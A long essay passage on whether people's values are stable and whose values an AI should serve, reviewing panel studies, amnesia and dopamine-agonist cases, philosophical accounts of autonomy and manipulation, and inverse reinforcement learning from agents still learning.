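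Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. The rank-order correlation averaged 0.53 between one survey and the next, and 0.44 between the first and the last. The average importance people gave to values changed mainly among Millennials, the youngest group, who came to care less about power and stimulation and more about security and self-direction. Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ordering of the values in 2008 and 2020. The median correlation was 0.70, but for a quarter of people it was below 0.47, and at least one person had almost exactly reversed the order.

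Most of the differences between neighbouring surveys probably came from passing moods or careless answers, because the correlation was about 0.53 between neighbouring surveys and still 0.44 between 2008 and 2020. If every difference had been a lasting change, and people's next answers had depended only on their latest ones, the correlation over those six steps would have fallen to about 0.02 (0.53 to the sixth power). If real values hardly changed from one survey to the next, dividing 0.44 by 0.53 gives a rough correlation of 0.83 for those values over the twelve years.

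*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) puts more weight on average levels and concludes that values keep developing. It uses surveys of 242 German peace activists from 1999, when they were about 28, to 2017, and of 7,833 other Germans born around the same time, surveyed between 1990 and 2016. Rank-order correlations between successive surveys ranged from 0.48 to 0.69 among the activists and from 0.32 to 0.72 in the larger sample. The activists' average rating for "conservation" values (social order, politeness and respect for tradition) rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale. The larger sample also moved towards conservation and concern for others, and away from ambition and adventure, mostly between people's mid-twenties and mid-thirties.

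But the survey of the larger sample measured conservation by asking how important it was to have a happy partnership and children. A man who rates children higher at 45 than he did at 21 may have changed his values, or his answer may reflect that he has since had children. Only 22% of that sample gave answers spanning the whole 26 years.

A value also seems to be more stable when it matters more to the person. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, surveyed 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart. The average correlation between the two surveys was 0.55 for values and 0.75 for personality traits. Most values were more stable among people who considered them important. For power over resources, the correlation was 0.92 around the 80th percentile of importance and 0.25 around the 20th. If this is right, the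 values that an AI would most need to serve are usually the ones that change least. But fewer than four in ten of the original respondents completed both surveys, and those who did were older, so the figures may exaggerate how stable most people's values are.

Teenagers' values are less settled than adults' but still partly stable. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (Vecchione, Spagnolo and Daniel) reports correlations of 0.30 to 0.56 between values measured three years apart.

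### Settled dispositions and active updating

The sociologists Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, devised a test for separating lasting changes from passing ones. They compare two models of how someone answers the same question year after year. On the settled dispositions model, the answer at time t is

y_t = b + ν_t

where b is a baseline that the person formed before the study and ν_t is whatever happens to influence them at the time. On the active updating model, it is

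y_t = y_{t−1} + ν_t

so each new influence becomes part of the starting point for the next answer.

With three surveys, the models make different predictions. If people have settled baselines, their first answer is as good a guide to their third as their second is. If they update, the second answer already includes everything useful in the first. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated

expected y_3 = α + β[φy_2 + (1 − φ)y_1]

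where α is a constant, β shows how consistent people's answers are, and φ shows how much more the second answer matters than the first. A φ of 0.5 fits settled dispositions, and updating pushes it towards 1.

They applied the test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which interviewed Americans three times over four years. About 40% of the questions showed no sign of updating, and most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6. One question was whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been temporary, about 129 people would have given their new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. That leaves about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, who seem to have changed their minds for good. Most questions gave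 a similar result, and on none did lasting change exceed 5% of the sample. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and for public behaviour such as going to church.

*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) applied a second method to the same surveys, using all three answers instead of only predicting the last. This method favoured settled dispositions in 71% of 536 tests and active updating in 16%. Only three questions, about reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home, favoured updating in every group of respondents. The gun result is reassuring about the method, because a gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it, so a change in that answer should last.

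Four years may be too short to detect slow change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used surveys lasting up to 36 years and a model that allowed each person to follow a steady trend. This model fitted best for 297 of 428 questions. But *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, reports that people changed by an average of only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. They argue that the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because change can be detectable on most questions and still be small. Across 609 questions from five countries, they estimate that change during the surveys accounted for less than 10% of the systematic differences between people. Their method can't distinguish many people changing slightly from a few changing a great deal, and it counts a change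 that later reverses as noise.

If most adults have settled baselines, how they decide now is a good guide to how they will decide in ten years. But an examiner who reads someone's brain on a single day finds b + ν_t, which includes that day's mood as well as the baseline. Someone who thinks values lie in the present policy has to say whether the mood counts. If it doesn't, the examiner needs a way to find the baseline, such as checking how the person would decide in other moods.

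The surveys are much weaker evidence about where reflection would lead. Few respondents can have spent those years hearing the best arguments on every side. Marge's dislike of frog legs would have looked like a settled disposition in any survey, however long, that ended before the first dinner party.

What survey answers measure depends on the definition of values. Byrnes prefers to define a person's values as what they say when asked, and surveys measure that fairly directly. On the other views, an answer is only evidence of a person's values, and a questionnaire can't distinguish an innate reward from a learned one. Many of the General Social Survey's questions concern policies rather than values. People may also repeat an old answer because it suits their picture of themselves. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* provides some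 evidence against this. It compared people's ratings of their own values with ratings by others who knew them. The others' ratings were just as stable over three years, although friends can have fixed ideas about a person too.

### How much people expect to change

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) found that people expect their values to change less in the next ten years than people ten years older remember theirs changing in the last ten. They asked 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 to rate the importance of ten values. Some then predicted how they would answer in ten years, and others recalled how they would have answered ten years earlier. Quoidbach and colleagues compared, for example, the predictions of people aged 30 with the memories of people aged 40. The gap was smaller among older people but still present among those over 50.

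Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, soon objected that the comparison relies on memory, so people might predict their future accurately but exaggerate how much they have already changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to check this for personality, using a measure on which a higher number means less change. The figure was 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change. For actual change, it was 0.52 in a separate sample of 3,808 adults who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. This suggests that people remembered roughly the right amount of change but predicted too little. However, the check compared different people who had taken different tests, and it didn't cover values.

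Harris and Busseri (2019) compared people's predictions of their life satisfaction in a long-running American survey with what later happened. They concluded that most people were accurate or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that this analysis relied on averages, which can stay the same while individuals' satisfaction rises and falls. They reanalysed the data for 3,909 people and found that individuals' satisfaction changed by about 0.15 points more than predicted. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, stood by their original conclusion.

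Kiley and Vaisey's distinction suggests another problem. Random variation in people's answers makes measured change look larger than predicted change, because people make their predictions in the same sitting as their first answers. Suppose a man's baseline is 7, but he happens to answer 6 one year and 8 ten years later. If he had predicted no change, he would have been right about his baseline, yet he would appear to have underestimated the change by two points. Random variation can't explain the gap between predictions and memories, since people report those in one sitting too. The illusion may well be real, but these studies probably don't show how large it is for values. There is still reason to be cautious about relying on a person's own forecast of how their values will change.

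### Preferences without new memories

People with severe anterograde amnesia can form few or no lasting memories of new events, usually because of damage to the hippocampus and nearby parts of the brain. Perhaps the best-known example is Clive Wearing, a British musician who fell ill with encephalitis in 1985. He could remember new events for only a few seconds, but he could still play the piano. He also greeted his wife with delight each time she came into the room, as if they had been apart for years.

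The four views imply whether a patient with brain damage still has a certain value, though they don't predict what the damage will do. One can compare what they imply with what people who know the patient would say. Hardly anyone would deny that Wearing still valued his wife. If values lie in how a person decides now, he did, because he was still disposed to embrace her and to want her near him. If they lie in what drives learning, he presumably did too, since her company was still rewarding. The case therefore doesn't help to choose between those two views.

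Amnesia leaves much of people's learning intact, so the deep love of someone with severe amnesia need not count against Arpaly and Schroeder, who define desire by its role in learning. In 1985, Marcia Johnson and colleagues showed photographs of two men to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder usually linked to heavy drinking, and told them stories that made one man sound good and the other bad. About three weeks later, the patients remembered almost nothing of the stories, but they mostly preferred the man who had been made to sound good. In 2001, Matthew Lieberman and colleagues had amnesic patients rank a set of art prints, choose between pairs of them and then rank them again. Like other people, the patients ranked the prints they had chosen higher than before and the prints they had rejected lower, although they had no memory of choosing.

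The views do differ on these changes. If values lie in the present policy, the patients came to value the good man and the chosen prints more. If values lie in a person's standards for changing their values, they did so only if those standards support the change. A patient who heard the stories again would probably approve of preferring the good man. Having once picked a print is a much poorer reason for liking it, so that change looks more like value drift. Neither experiment suggests that the patients' innate rewards changed.

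Amnesia is a problem for the view that values lie where reflection would lead, because reflection needs memory. If Ana had Wearing's amnesia, she would forget the argument for giving away 20% of her money before she heard the one for 80%, and might go on saying 50% for the rest of her life. The limit of her reflection would then be more or less where she started. An AI could instead work out what she would conclude if her memory were repaired. That seems a better guide to what she values, but the stated conditions would then have to include the repair.

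Amnesia does have some effect on choices. In 2019, Akram Bakkour and colleagues found that patients with damage to the hippocampus took longer than healthy people to choose between snacks, and chose less consistently. One explanation is that people partly work out how much they want something when they choose, by drawing on their memories. This gives some support to Benson-Tilsen's doubt that a value can be separated from the rest of the mind.

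Such studies usually involve few patients, whose injuries differ. Most of these patients keep many memories from before their injuries. Wearing still knew who his wife was, so his case shows only that a value can survive when someone can't form new memories.

### Gambling and dopamine agonists

Parkinson's disease destroys neurons that produce dopamine. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that act on the brain's dopamine receptors much as dopamine does. Some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

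Estimates of how many people with Parkinson's develop problems with impulse control range from 2.6% to 34.8%, according to *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021). Much depends on what researchers count. In a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, about 45% of patients reported at least one such problem, but the list included excessive hobbies, and only 4.2% reported pathological gambling. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) examined 470 patients in Luxembourg and found signs of a disorder in 15.4% of those taking agonists and 6.9% of the rest. In a group followed for two years, these signs became more common among patients on the drugs.

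In these observational studies, doctors decided who took the drugs, so other differences between the patients could explain part of the gap. Binck and colleagues identified the disorder from a single item on a rating scale, and people who gamble in secret may not admit it to a researcher.

Patients who stop taking the drug provide better evidence that it caused the behaviours. In the European survey, most of the behaviours were less common among former users than among current ones. In a small 2008 follow-up by Eugenia Mamikonyan and colleagues, 10 of the 12 patients who had stopped taking their agonist or greatly reduced the dose no longer met the criteria for a disorder. Not everyone recovers, and some patients suffer anxiety and cravings when they come off the drug.

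One explanation is that the drugs distort learning. Michael Frank and colleagues found in 2004 that Parkinson's patients on dopamine medication learned better from good outcomes than from bad ones, while patients off medication did the opposite. A drug that keeps stimulating the receptors could hide the dip in dopamine that normally follows a disappointment.

Suppose a slot machine costs a man 1 nine times out of ten and pays him 7 the rest of the time, so that he loses 0.2 per play on average. With the ordinary learning rule, his learned value for the machine would hover around −0.2. Now suppose that the drug makes him learn only a fifth as fast from losses as from wins. His estimate V stops rising, on average, when

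0.1 × (7 − V) = 0.9 × 0.2 × (V + 1)

which makes V about 1.9. He would come to expect a good return from a machine that was steadily taking his money.

If this were the whole explanation, stopping the drug wouldn't remove the urge. His learned value would stay at 1.9 until he played again and learned normally from his losses. The drug might instead increase the pull of a learned cue, as a salt shortage did for Robinson and Berridge's rats. Then the urge should fade as the drug leaves his body, even if he never plays again. The follow-up doesn't show which explanation is right, because the interviews took place long after the change in treatment, and there was no control over whether patients gambled in the meantime.

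The four views can now be applied to a man who starts gambling on the drug and loses interest after he stops taking it.

| Where values lie | While he takes the drug | After the urge has gone |
|---|---|---|
| How he decides now | He values gambling | He doesn't value gambling |
| What drives learning (innate rewards only) | He values gambling no more than before, if the drug distorts only what he learns | The same |
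| Where reflection would lead | It depends on whether he reflects with the drug or without it | The same, if the conditions haven't changed |
| His standards for changing his values | He doesn't value gambling, if his own standards oppose the change | The same, if his standards haven't changed |

The first view fits the rise and fall of his gambling most closely. So does Pober's theory, if the drug raises the reward that his brain expects, as in the earlier case of addiction. But once he is off the drug, the man may say that he never really wanted to lose his savings. His remark could fit all three of the other views, provided that he reflects without the drug, so it gives little help in choosing between them, and he may also be making excuses.

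A patient who welcomes the change is harder to classify. Suppose a woman takes an agonist and begins to paint for hours every day. She might be sorry when her doctor lowers the dose. Her old standards neither required nor forbade painting, and whether a change caused by a drug can count as her own is a separate question. If values lie in how she decides now, she values painting, and an AI serving her would buy her more canvas. If they lie in the learning that shapes her decisions, her most basic values haven't changed as long as her innate rewards haven't. She might come to love painting more if she reflected on it while taking the drug, but reflecting without the drug might leave her indifferent.

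## Whether it matters how a value was acquired

A dopamine agonist led the woman to start painting, so one might doubt that her love of painting is really her own. Philosophers discuss such cases as questions of autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), autonomous people govern themselves, and the desires and values that move them are in some sense their own. On structural accounts, whether a value is a person's own depends only on their present state, while on historical accounts it also depends on how they came to have it.

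### Present endorsement

According to Harry Frankfurt's 1971 structural account, people govern themselves when they have a second-order desire to be moved by the desire that does move them. Frankfurt later added that they must be wholehearted, with no reservations about the desire, and that it must fit reasonably well with the rest of their minds. An addict who takes a drug because of a craving but wishes it didn't move him doesn't govern himself, while a contented addict does, on a strict version of this approach, even if he couldn't resist the craving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) adds that, on such accounts, the source of the contentment makes no difference. McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, quotes Frankfurt as saying that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts".

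This account distinguishes the painter from a man who gambles while taking the same drug and hates himself for gambling. Painting is her own value if she is wholeheartedly glad to do it, but gambling isn't one of his values.

A common objection is that outside forces can shape a person's endorsements as easily as their desires. The endorsements then seem to need endorsing too, which leads to the same regress as judging standards by other standards. Requiring all of a person's attitudes to fit together doesn't help much, because, as Christman (1991) points out in *Autonomy and Personal History*, brainwashers could give someone a perfectly coherent set of desires and even condition her to follow their plan for the rest of her life.

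### Christman's test

John Christman therefore looks at how the desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions, which come to this:

1. The person didn't resist the development of the desire when attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had attended to it.
2. Their lack of resistance didn't result from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
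3. Their reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

If Marge thinks people should judge food by trying it, she would presumably have let her liking for frog legs grow if she had watched it growing. If she pities frogs, she would have resisted, so the liking would fail the test. The test is more lenient than agential identity in MetaEthical.AI, which counts against changes that a person's higher-order criteria didn't bring about. The fondness that the man slowly developed for the river in his new city passes if he wouldn't have minded it growing, even if he has no standard about rivers.

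For the painter, the answer may depend on whether we imagine her considering how she came to value painting before her treatment or now. Before it, she might have been alarmed to learn that a drug would soon have her painting for hours every day. Now she would probably be unconcerned, but the drug may be the reason. Christman's second condition could rule out her present opinion, but only if the drug inhibits reflection and doesn't just change what she enjoys.

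### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele devised the best-known case against structural accounts in 1995. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her equally talented colleague Beth values many other things more than work, for reasons she has worked out over years. Their dean wants Beth to be more productive, so he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and then brainwashers who secretly erase Beth's competing values and install Ann's. Beth is surprised by her new zest for work, but decides that her old life must have grown stale. When she reflects on her new values, she wholeheartedly supports them.

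The case gives the following argument:

1. Ann and Beth now share every psychological feature that a structural account counts.
2. Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own.
3. Beth's devotion to philosophy is not her own.
4. So whether a value is someone's own doesn't depend only on their present psychology.

Frankfurt has to reject the third premise, since he thinks people are responsible for what they do after a manipulator gives them a new character.

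Philosophers also use cases like Beth's in an argument that nobody acts freely if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. The first premise is that a person manipulated as the dean manipulated Beth doesn't act freely and isn't morally responsible. The second is that ordinary people in a deterministic world don't differ from her in any way that matters to freedom. Anyone who thinks freedom is compatible with determinism must reject one of these premises. A historical theorist can reject the second, because Ann's history differs from Beth's, but Frankfurt has to reject the first, which most people find harder to deny.

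But pointing to a difference in history won't answer every version of the argument. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes Mele's case of Ernie. A goddess who knows the laws of a deterministic world creates a fertilised egg, knowing it will grow into a man who does a certain thing thirty years later. Nobody interferes with Ernie after that, and his capacities for reflection develop normally. A historical theorist who objects to brainwashing because it bypasses those capacities can't make the same objection to Ernie's case.

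### An adult with no past

McKenna answers the case of Beth with a case that favours the structural view. A god creates Suzie Instant as a healthy thirty-year-old with a full set of adult values and false memories to match. She believes that she worked to acquire her values, and she can control herself and respond to reasons as well as anyone. The same god creates Suzie Normal, who grows from a fertilised egg and at thirty is exactly like Suzie Instant. McKenna thinks that if Suzie Normal acts freely, it is arbitrary to deny that Suzie Instant does just because her character took a moment to form instead of thirty years.

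If we suppose that Suzie Instant has the same values as Ann and Beth, she matches them too. So if her present state is enough to make her free, Beth's should be enough to make Beth free.

Historical theorists can respond in two ways. Those who require a good history, such as John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, have to say that Suzie isn't responsible for what she does, because they think people must first come to see themselves as responsible agents, on the basis of appropriate evidence. Mele requires only the absence of a bad history. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, defends a condition that covers people who were responsible for a long-standing system of values that ruled out even wanting to do a certain thing. If someone else suddenly reverses those values without their consent, and they then do that thing because of the new values, they aren't responsible for it. Suzie has no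 earlier values to reverse, so this condition doesn't rule out her being responsible.

Mele is officially undecided about such beings. Some philosophers doubt that they could have thoughts at all, because they think that what a thought is about depends on its causes. To avoid that doubt, Mele imagines "minutelings", human bodies that grow up unconscious and then, with one minute left to live, receive a copy of a real person's psychology. He doesn't take a stand on whether minutelings are responsible for what they do in that minute.

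| View | Is Ann's devotion her own? | Beth's? | Suzie Instant's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Historical, requiring a good history | Yes | No | No |
| Historical, requiring only that there be no bad history | Yes | No | Possibly |

The last row fits most people's reactions best, but McKenna doubts that it is stable. He imagines another Ann, who absorbed her values from two obsessive professors and never questioned them. If the dean reprogrammed her, he wouldn't destroy a character she had worked to build. McKenna thinks the best explanation of what the dean would take from her is the opportunity to shape her own values. But Suzie never had that opportunity either, so this explanation counts against her as well as Beth.

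### What each side must accept

On the structural view, Beth's devotion to philosophy is as much her own as Ann's is hers. McKenna offers four ways to make this easier to accept. First, Ann may be responsible for more than Beth, since she is responsible for becoming the person she is as well as for what she does. Second, people may confuse the wrong the dean did to Beth with a lack of responsibility in her. Third, if we vividly imagine Beth cheating someone out of their money, with all of Ann's ability to understand and resist, resentment may begin to seem appropriate. Fourth, there can be good reasons not to blame someone who deserves blame. If the brainwashers restored the old Beth the next morning, blaming her would be as pointless as continuing to blame someone who had just died.

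McKenna claims only that historical theorists haven't refuted the structural view, not that it is true. He still thinks Beth's case has force.

His defence is more convincing about responsibility than about value extraction. One can hold Beth responsible for neglecting her friends and still think she values them less because of the dean's wishes, not her own. According to De Marco and Cyr, Fischer has suggested that people's intuitions about manipulated agents are really about autonomy, and that responsibility doesn't require autonomy. If so, a structural theorist could be right about whom to blame but still wrong about whose values an AI is serving. The structural view also implies that if an AI made a programmer love iron atoms, and the programmer endorsed that love, the AI could truthfully describe it as the programmer's own.

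Historical theorists have to accept that even a perfect description of a person's brain may not show whether their values are their own. Beth's memories of her old life would give an examiner a clue, but the brainwashers could have replaced those too. McKenna adds that many ordinary people may never have had much opportunity to assess their values, and that those who did may have known too little to choose well. A demanding historical account could therefore imply that few people's values are their own.

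Children are a further difficulty, because nobody chooses their first values. Mele imagines Mickey, a kind young boy who is just becoming responsible for what he does. Manipulators give him a rascal's values overnight, and the next morning he is unkind to a playmate. McKenna thinks that how such young children get their values makes no difference, because they get them by luck either way. Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame Mickey, who had already learned a little from the results of his behaviour and would probably have been kind without the interference.

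Even if Beth's new values aren't her own, an AI still has to decide what to do for her. The brainwashers erased her old values, and reinstalling them without her agreement would do to the present Beth what the dean did to the earlier one. The AI could tell her what happened and let her decide, but she would decide by the values the dean gave her. Some philosophers think the real question is whether she is still the same person. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* notes that manipulation cases raise this puzzle, and argues that how people acquire their values is largely irrelevant to their responsibility.

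### Preferences shaped by deprivation

Most people whose values have a troubling origin were never brainwashed. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster described adaptive preferences, which people form when they unconsciously stop wanting what they can't have. The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour.

Suppose Tess grows up in a village whose school doesn't admit girls, and she doesn't want to study. If she is wholeheartedly content, the preference is her own on Frankfurt's account. Mele's condition doesn't apply, because nobody suddenly replaced a system of values she had already formed. Christman's test might exclude the preference, but only if something in the village inhibited her reflection. If everyone she knew took it for granted that girls don't study, she may never have thought of resisting. She would then resemble the people in Christman's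 own warning, whose conditioning lasts a lifetime.

Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning and from deliberate efforts to want less. One sign of adaptation is that the preference changes back when the options do. If the school opened to girls and Tess soon wanted to go, her earlier contentment would look like adaptation to being excluded. If she had tried studying and disliked it, she probably still wouldn't want to go. The sign isn't conclusive. After forty years, Tess might not change her mind even if her contentment began as adaptation. And Marge's distaste for frog legs disappears once she tries them, although nobody ever kept them from her.

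Some philosophers hold that people are autonomous only if they form their preferences free from other people's constraints. Critics object that this denies autonomy to anyone who thoughtfully chooses a life of obedience, such as a nun, and so favours some ways of life over others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* observes that people in diverse societies disagree deeply about the worth of such lives. But an account that is neutral about such lives needs another way to distinguish the nun from Tess, presumably by what each was able to consider.

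### Choices that change the chooser

Sometimes people knowingly choose an experience that will change their values. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul discusses experiences that change people deeply and in ways they can't fully imagine beforehand. Becoming a parent is her main example.

*Choosing for Changing Selves I* asks which values should guide such a choice, those the person has when choosing or those they will have when the effects arrive. Suppose a woman now rates a life without children at 8 and life as a parent at 5. If she stays childless, her ratings won't change. If she has a child, she will come to rate life as a parent at 9. By her present values she shouldn't have a child, but if she does, she will be glad of it. Let w be the weight she gives to the values she would have after choosing. Staying childless scores 8 whatever w is, while having a child scores

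5(1 − w) + 9w = 5 + 4w

which is more than 8 only if w is above 0.75. So a parent and a non-parent who are equally rational could disagree about what she should do, simply because they give different weights to her future self. The sum also assumes that 8 means the same before and after the change.

Paul raises a more fundamental objection, that the woman can't work out the 9 in advance because she doesn't know what being a parent would be like for her. Paul suggests that she could instead choose by asking whether she wants to discover that life and the preferences that come with it.

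If the woman has the child, she will probably love it wholeheartedly, so on a structural account that love is her own. A historical account that required people to assess each new value critically before acquiring it would have trouble with this case, since parents often come to love a child without first assessing that love. De Marco and Cyr report that defenders of the structural view cite new parents and religious converts for this reason. These people change radically without foreseeing or controlling the change, yet others still hold them responsible for what they do. A historical theorist can reply that the mother chose to have a child, whereas Beth made no comparable choice.

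That reply doesn't cover someone transformed by nearly dying. De Marco and Cyr's example of an unchosen change is Natalie, a very kind woman who gets a killer's values from a strange electromagnetic storm while she sleeps. No one manipulated her, yet many people would hesitate to call the new values hers. Someone who nearly dies has learned something, perhaps how little their career matters to them, and may change in response, whereas Natalie learned nothing from the storm. This difference resembles Yudkowsky's distinction between an argument and a pill. The painter's drug is closer to the storm, unless the drug merely gave her the energy to discover that she liked painting.

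### Learning to value something on purpose

Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), describes people who work towards values they don't yet have. Someone might take a music class because they suspect classical music is worth loving, although it bores them now. They can't yet give a music lover's reasons, so they act on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which rest on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". As they learn to hear more in the music, they replace those early reasons with better ones.

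Unlike Paul's parent, who takes a leap, Callard's student guides the change step by step. This makes aspiration the most favourable case for a historical account, because the student's own efforts explain why they end up loving music. On a structural account, the love can count as theirs once they have it, but the account is less informative about the months when they sit through concerts bored, hoping to come to love music. An examiner who looked only at their enjoyment during those months would report that they don't value music. Their wish to value it would show up as a higher-order criterion, but a vague one, because they can't yet say what there is to love.

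Aspiration can also go wrong. A recruit to a cult may have an inkling that its teachings contain something wonderful and work just as hard to appreciate them. Callard's account explains how a person can rationally move towards a value they can't yet see clearly, but the recruit's effort doesn't guarantee that the teachings are worth appreciating or that the recruit is still free to give up.

### Ammann's question

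Nora Ammann, who writes about AI alignment, asks what makes a change of values legitimate. In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) first argues that people's values do genuinely change. People have limited minds, she reasons, and sometimes meet situations they had no way of representing before. They can't already have had hidden values about all of these situations, so they must sometimes form new ones. One objection is that people change only their means of getting what they already value. A man who learns to love poetry may just have found a new source of pleasure, much as someone who learns that a yellow box contains chocolates will want the box. Those who place values in innate rewards could accept this objection, but they would still need to say whether it matters how someone came to love poetry.

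Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommendation system starts showing them videos about it, and within weeks Finley is obsessed.

All three end up with the same value, so Ammann looks for the difference in the process. She proposes two connected criteria: how far the person determined the change, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. By these criteria, Daniel's change is largely legitimate, Elsa's is not, and Finley's is unclear. Finley could have stopped watching, but the system may have exploited weaknesses that made stopping harder. The painter's case is also unclear. She agreed to take the drug, but as a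 treatment for Parkinson's disease, and she could reverse the change only by giving up some of that treatment.

Ammann presents this as a starting point and intends to test it on parenting and education. Those will be hard cases because small children can't direct their own upbringing. She also thinks that preventing legitimate changes can be harmful. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* therefore argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor block legitimate ones.

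One can state these criteria without deciding in advance whether jazz is good or bad, or which values people should end up with. But using them means accepting that it is important for people to control how they change, and sometimes more important than the result. For example, the criteria would count against pressing a button that made everyone peaceful without giving them any say, and someone who cared only about ending war would disagree.

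They also need a view about which influences take away a person's control. Daniel's friend took him to his first concert, and the music then affected his emotions in ways he didn't choose. Most people would call that help and the cult's methods coercion, but the difference isn't just how strongly each affected the person.

People sometimes want to give up control. A novice may enter a monastery because she wants her superiors to shape her, and may think that the chance to turn back would weaken her commitment. If her free choice at the start makes the later changes legitimate, then the changes in Elsa might be legitimate too, if she knew the cult's methods when she joined. If it doesn't, the criteria favour people who like to keep their options open. Christman argues that, for any process that might seem to subvert autonomy, someone could autonomously want to form their choices that way.

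Each person's own standards could decide how much control they need. The criteria would then assume very little, but someone would have to choose which standards count when the change affects those standards too. The novice's present standards might permit a training that her later standards condemn, or the reverse. An AI could help Finley without an opinion about jazz, but it would need a view on how easy it should be for Finley to stop watching.

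## What can be inferred about a person who is still learning

The company behind Finley's recommendations can record every video Finley watches, but Finley chose those videos while still learning what was worth watching. The examiner in the earlier examples had a complete description of a person's brain, but no such description exists, so an AI would have to work from records of behaviour and partial brain data. Such evidence reveals a person's present choices much better than the rewards and learning rules behind them.

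### Inverse reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learner starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches someone's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. The observer usually assumes that the person already acts almost optimally, apart from occasional random mistakes.

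Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that even someone who always takes the best of several options shows only that the others are worse, not how much worse.

The assumption is more misleading when the person is still learning. Before the first dinner party, Marge orders chicken whenever she has the choice. An observer who assumes that she knows how much she would enjoy each dish will describe her present policy correctly but infer the wrong reward function. The observer will conclude that chicken is more rewarding to her than frog legs, although her reward is 0.8 for chicken and 2 for frog legs.

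When Stuart Russell introduced the problem to AI researchers in 1998, he asked whether an observer could determine a learner's reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning".

### Two models of a learner

Russell and three colleagues returned to his question in May 2026 in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's setting, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and receives rewards from a fixed reward function R*. An observer sees the choices but not the rewards, and tries to estimate R*.

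They model the learner in two ways. One is the no-regret learner. Regret is the reward the learner would have collected by taking the best option every time, minus what it actually collected:

regret = T × R*(a*) − [R*(a_1) + R*(a_2) + … + R*(a_T)]

where T is the number of choices, a* is the best option and a_t is the learner's choice at time t. A no-regret learner can go on making mistakes, but its regret must grow more slowly than T. If regret is at most √T, for example, the average loss per choice is at most 0.1 after 100 choices and 0.01 after 10,000. A greedy Marge who settles on chicken for life doesn't qualify, because she loses 1.2 at every dinner.

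The other model is the Boltzmann learner, which has a current estimate R̂_t of the rewards and chooses option a with probability

p_t(a) ∝ exp(β R̂_t(a))

At β = 0 the learner chooses at random, and at a high β it nearly always takes the option it thinks best. It learns in the sense that its estimates approach R*, with a total error that grows more slowly than T. But β stays fixed, so the learner still sometimes chooses worse options even when it knows how good each option is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues stress that these choices represent a limited ability to optimise, not exploration.

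An observer watching a no-regret learner can find the best option by always guessing the learner's last choice. The observer then repeats the learner's choices one step late, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most the learner's regret plus 1 for the first guess. If the learner moves between different situations, the observer can do this separately for each one.

No method is guaranteed to recover the rest of the reward function. To prove this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a learner that makes the same choice every time. It has no regret whether its chosen option is the only one worth anything or all the options are equally good. The observer sees identical behaviour in both cases, so any estimate must be badly wrong in at least one of them, however long the observer watches. This is a worst case, and a learner that tried everything many times might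 reveal more.

### Frog legs, eel and snails

Suppose that Marge now eats every Friday at a restaurant that serves frog legs, eel and snails, and that she always orders frog legs. Her orders fit all three of these reward functions:

| Dish | If she also likes eel | If she also likes snails | If she likes all three equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog legs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eel | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Snails | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

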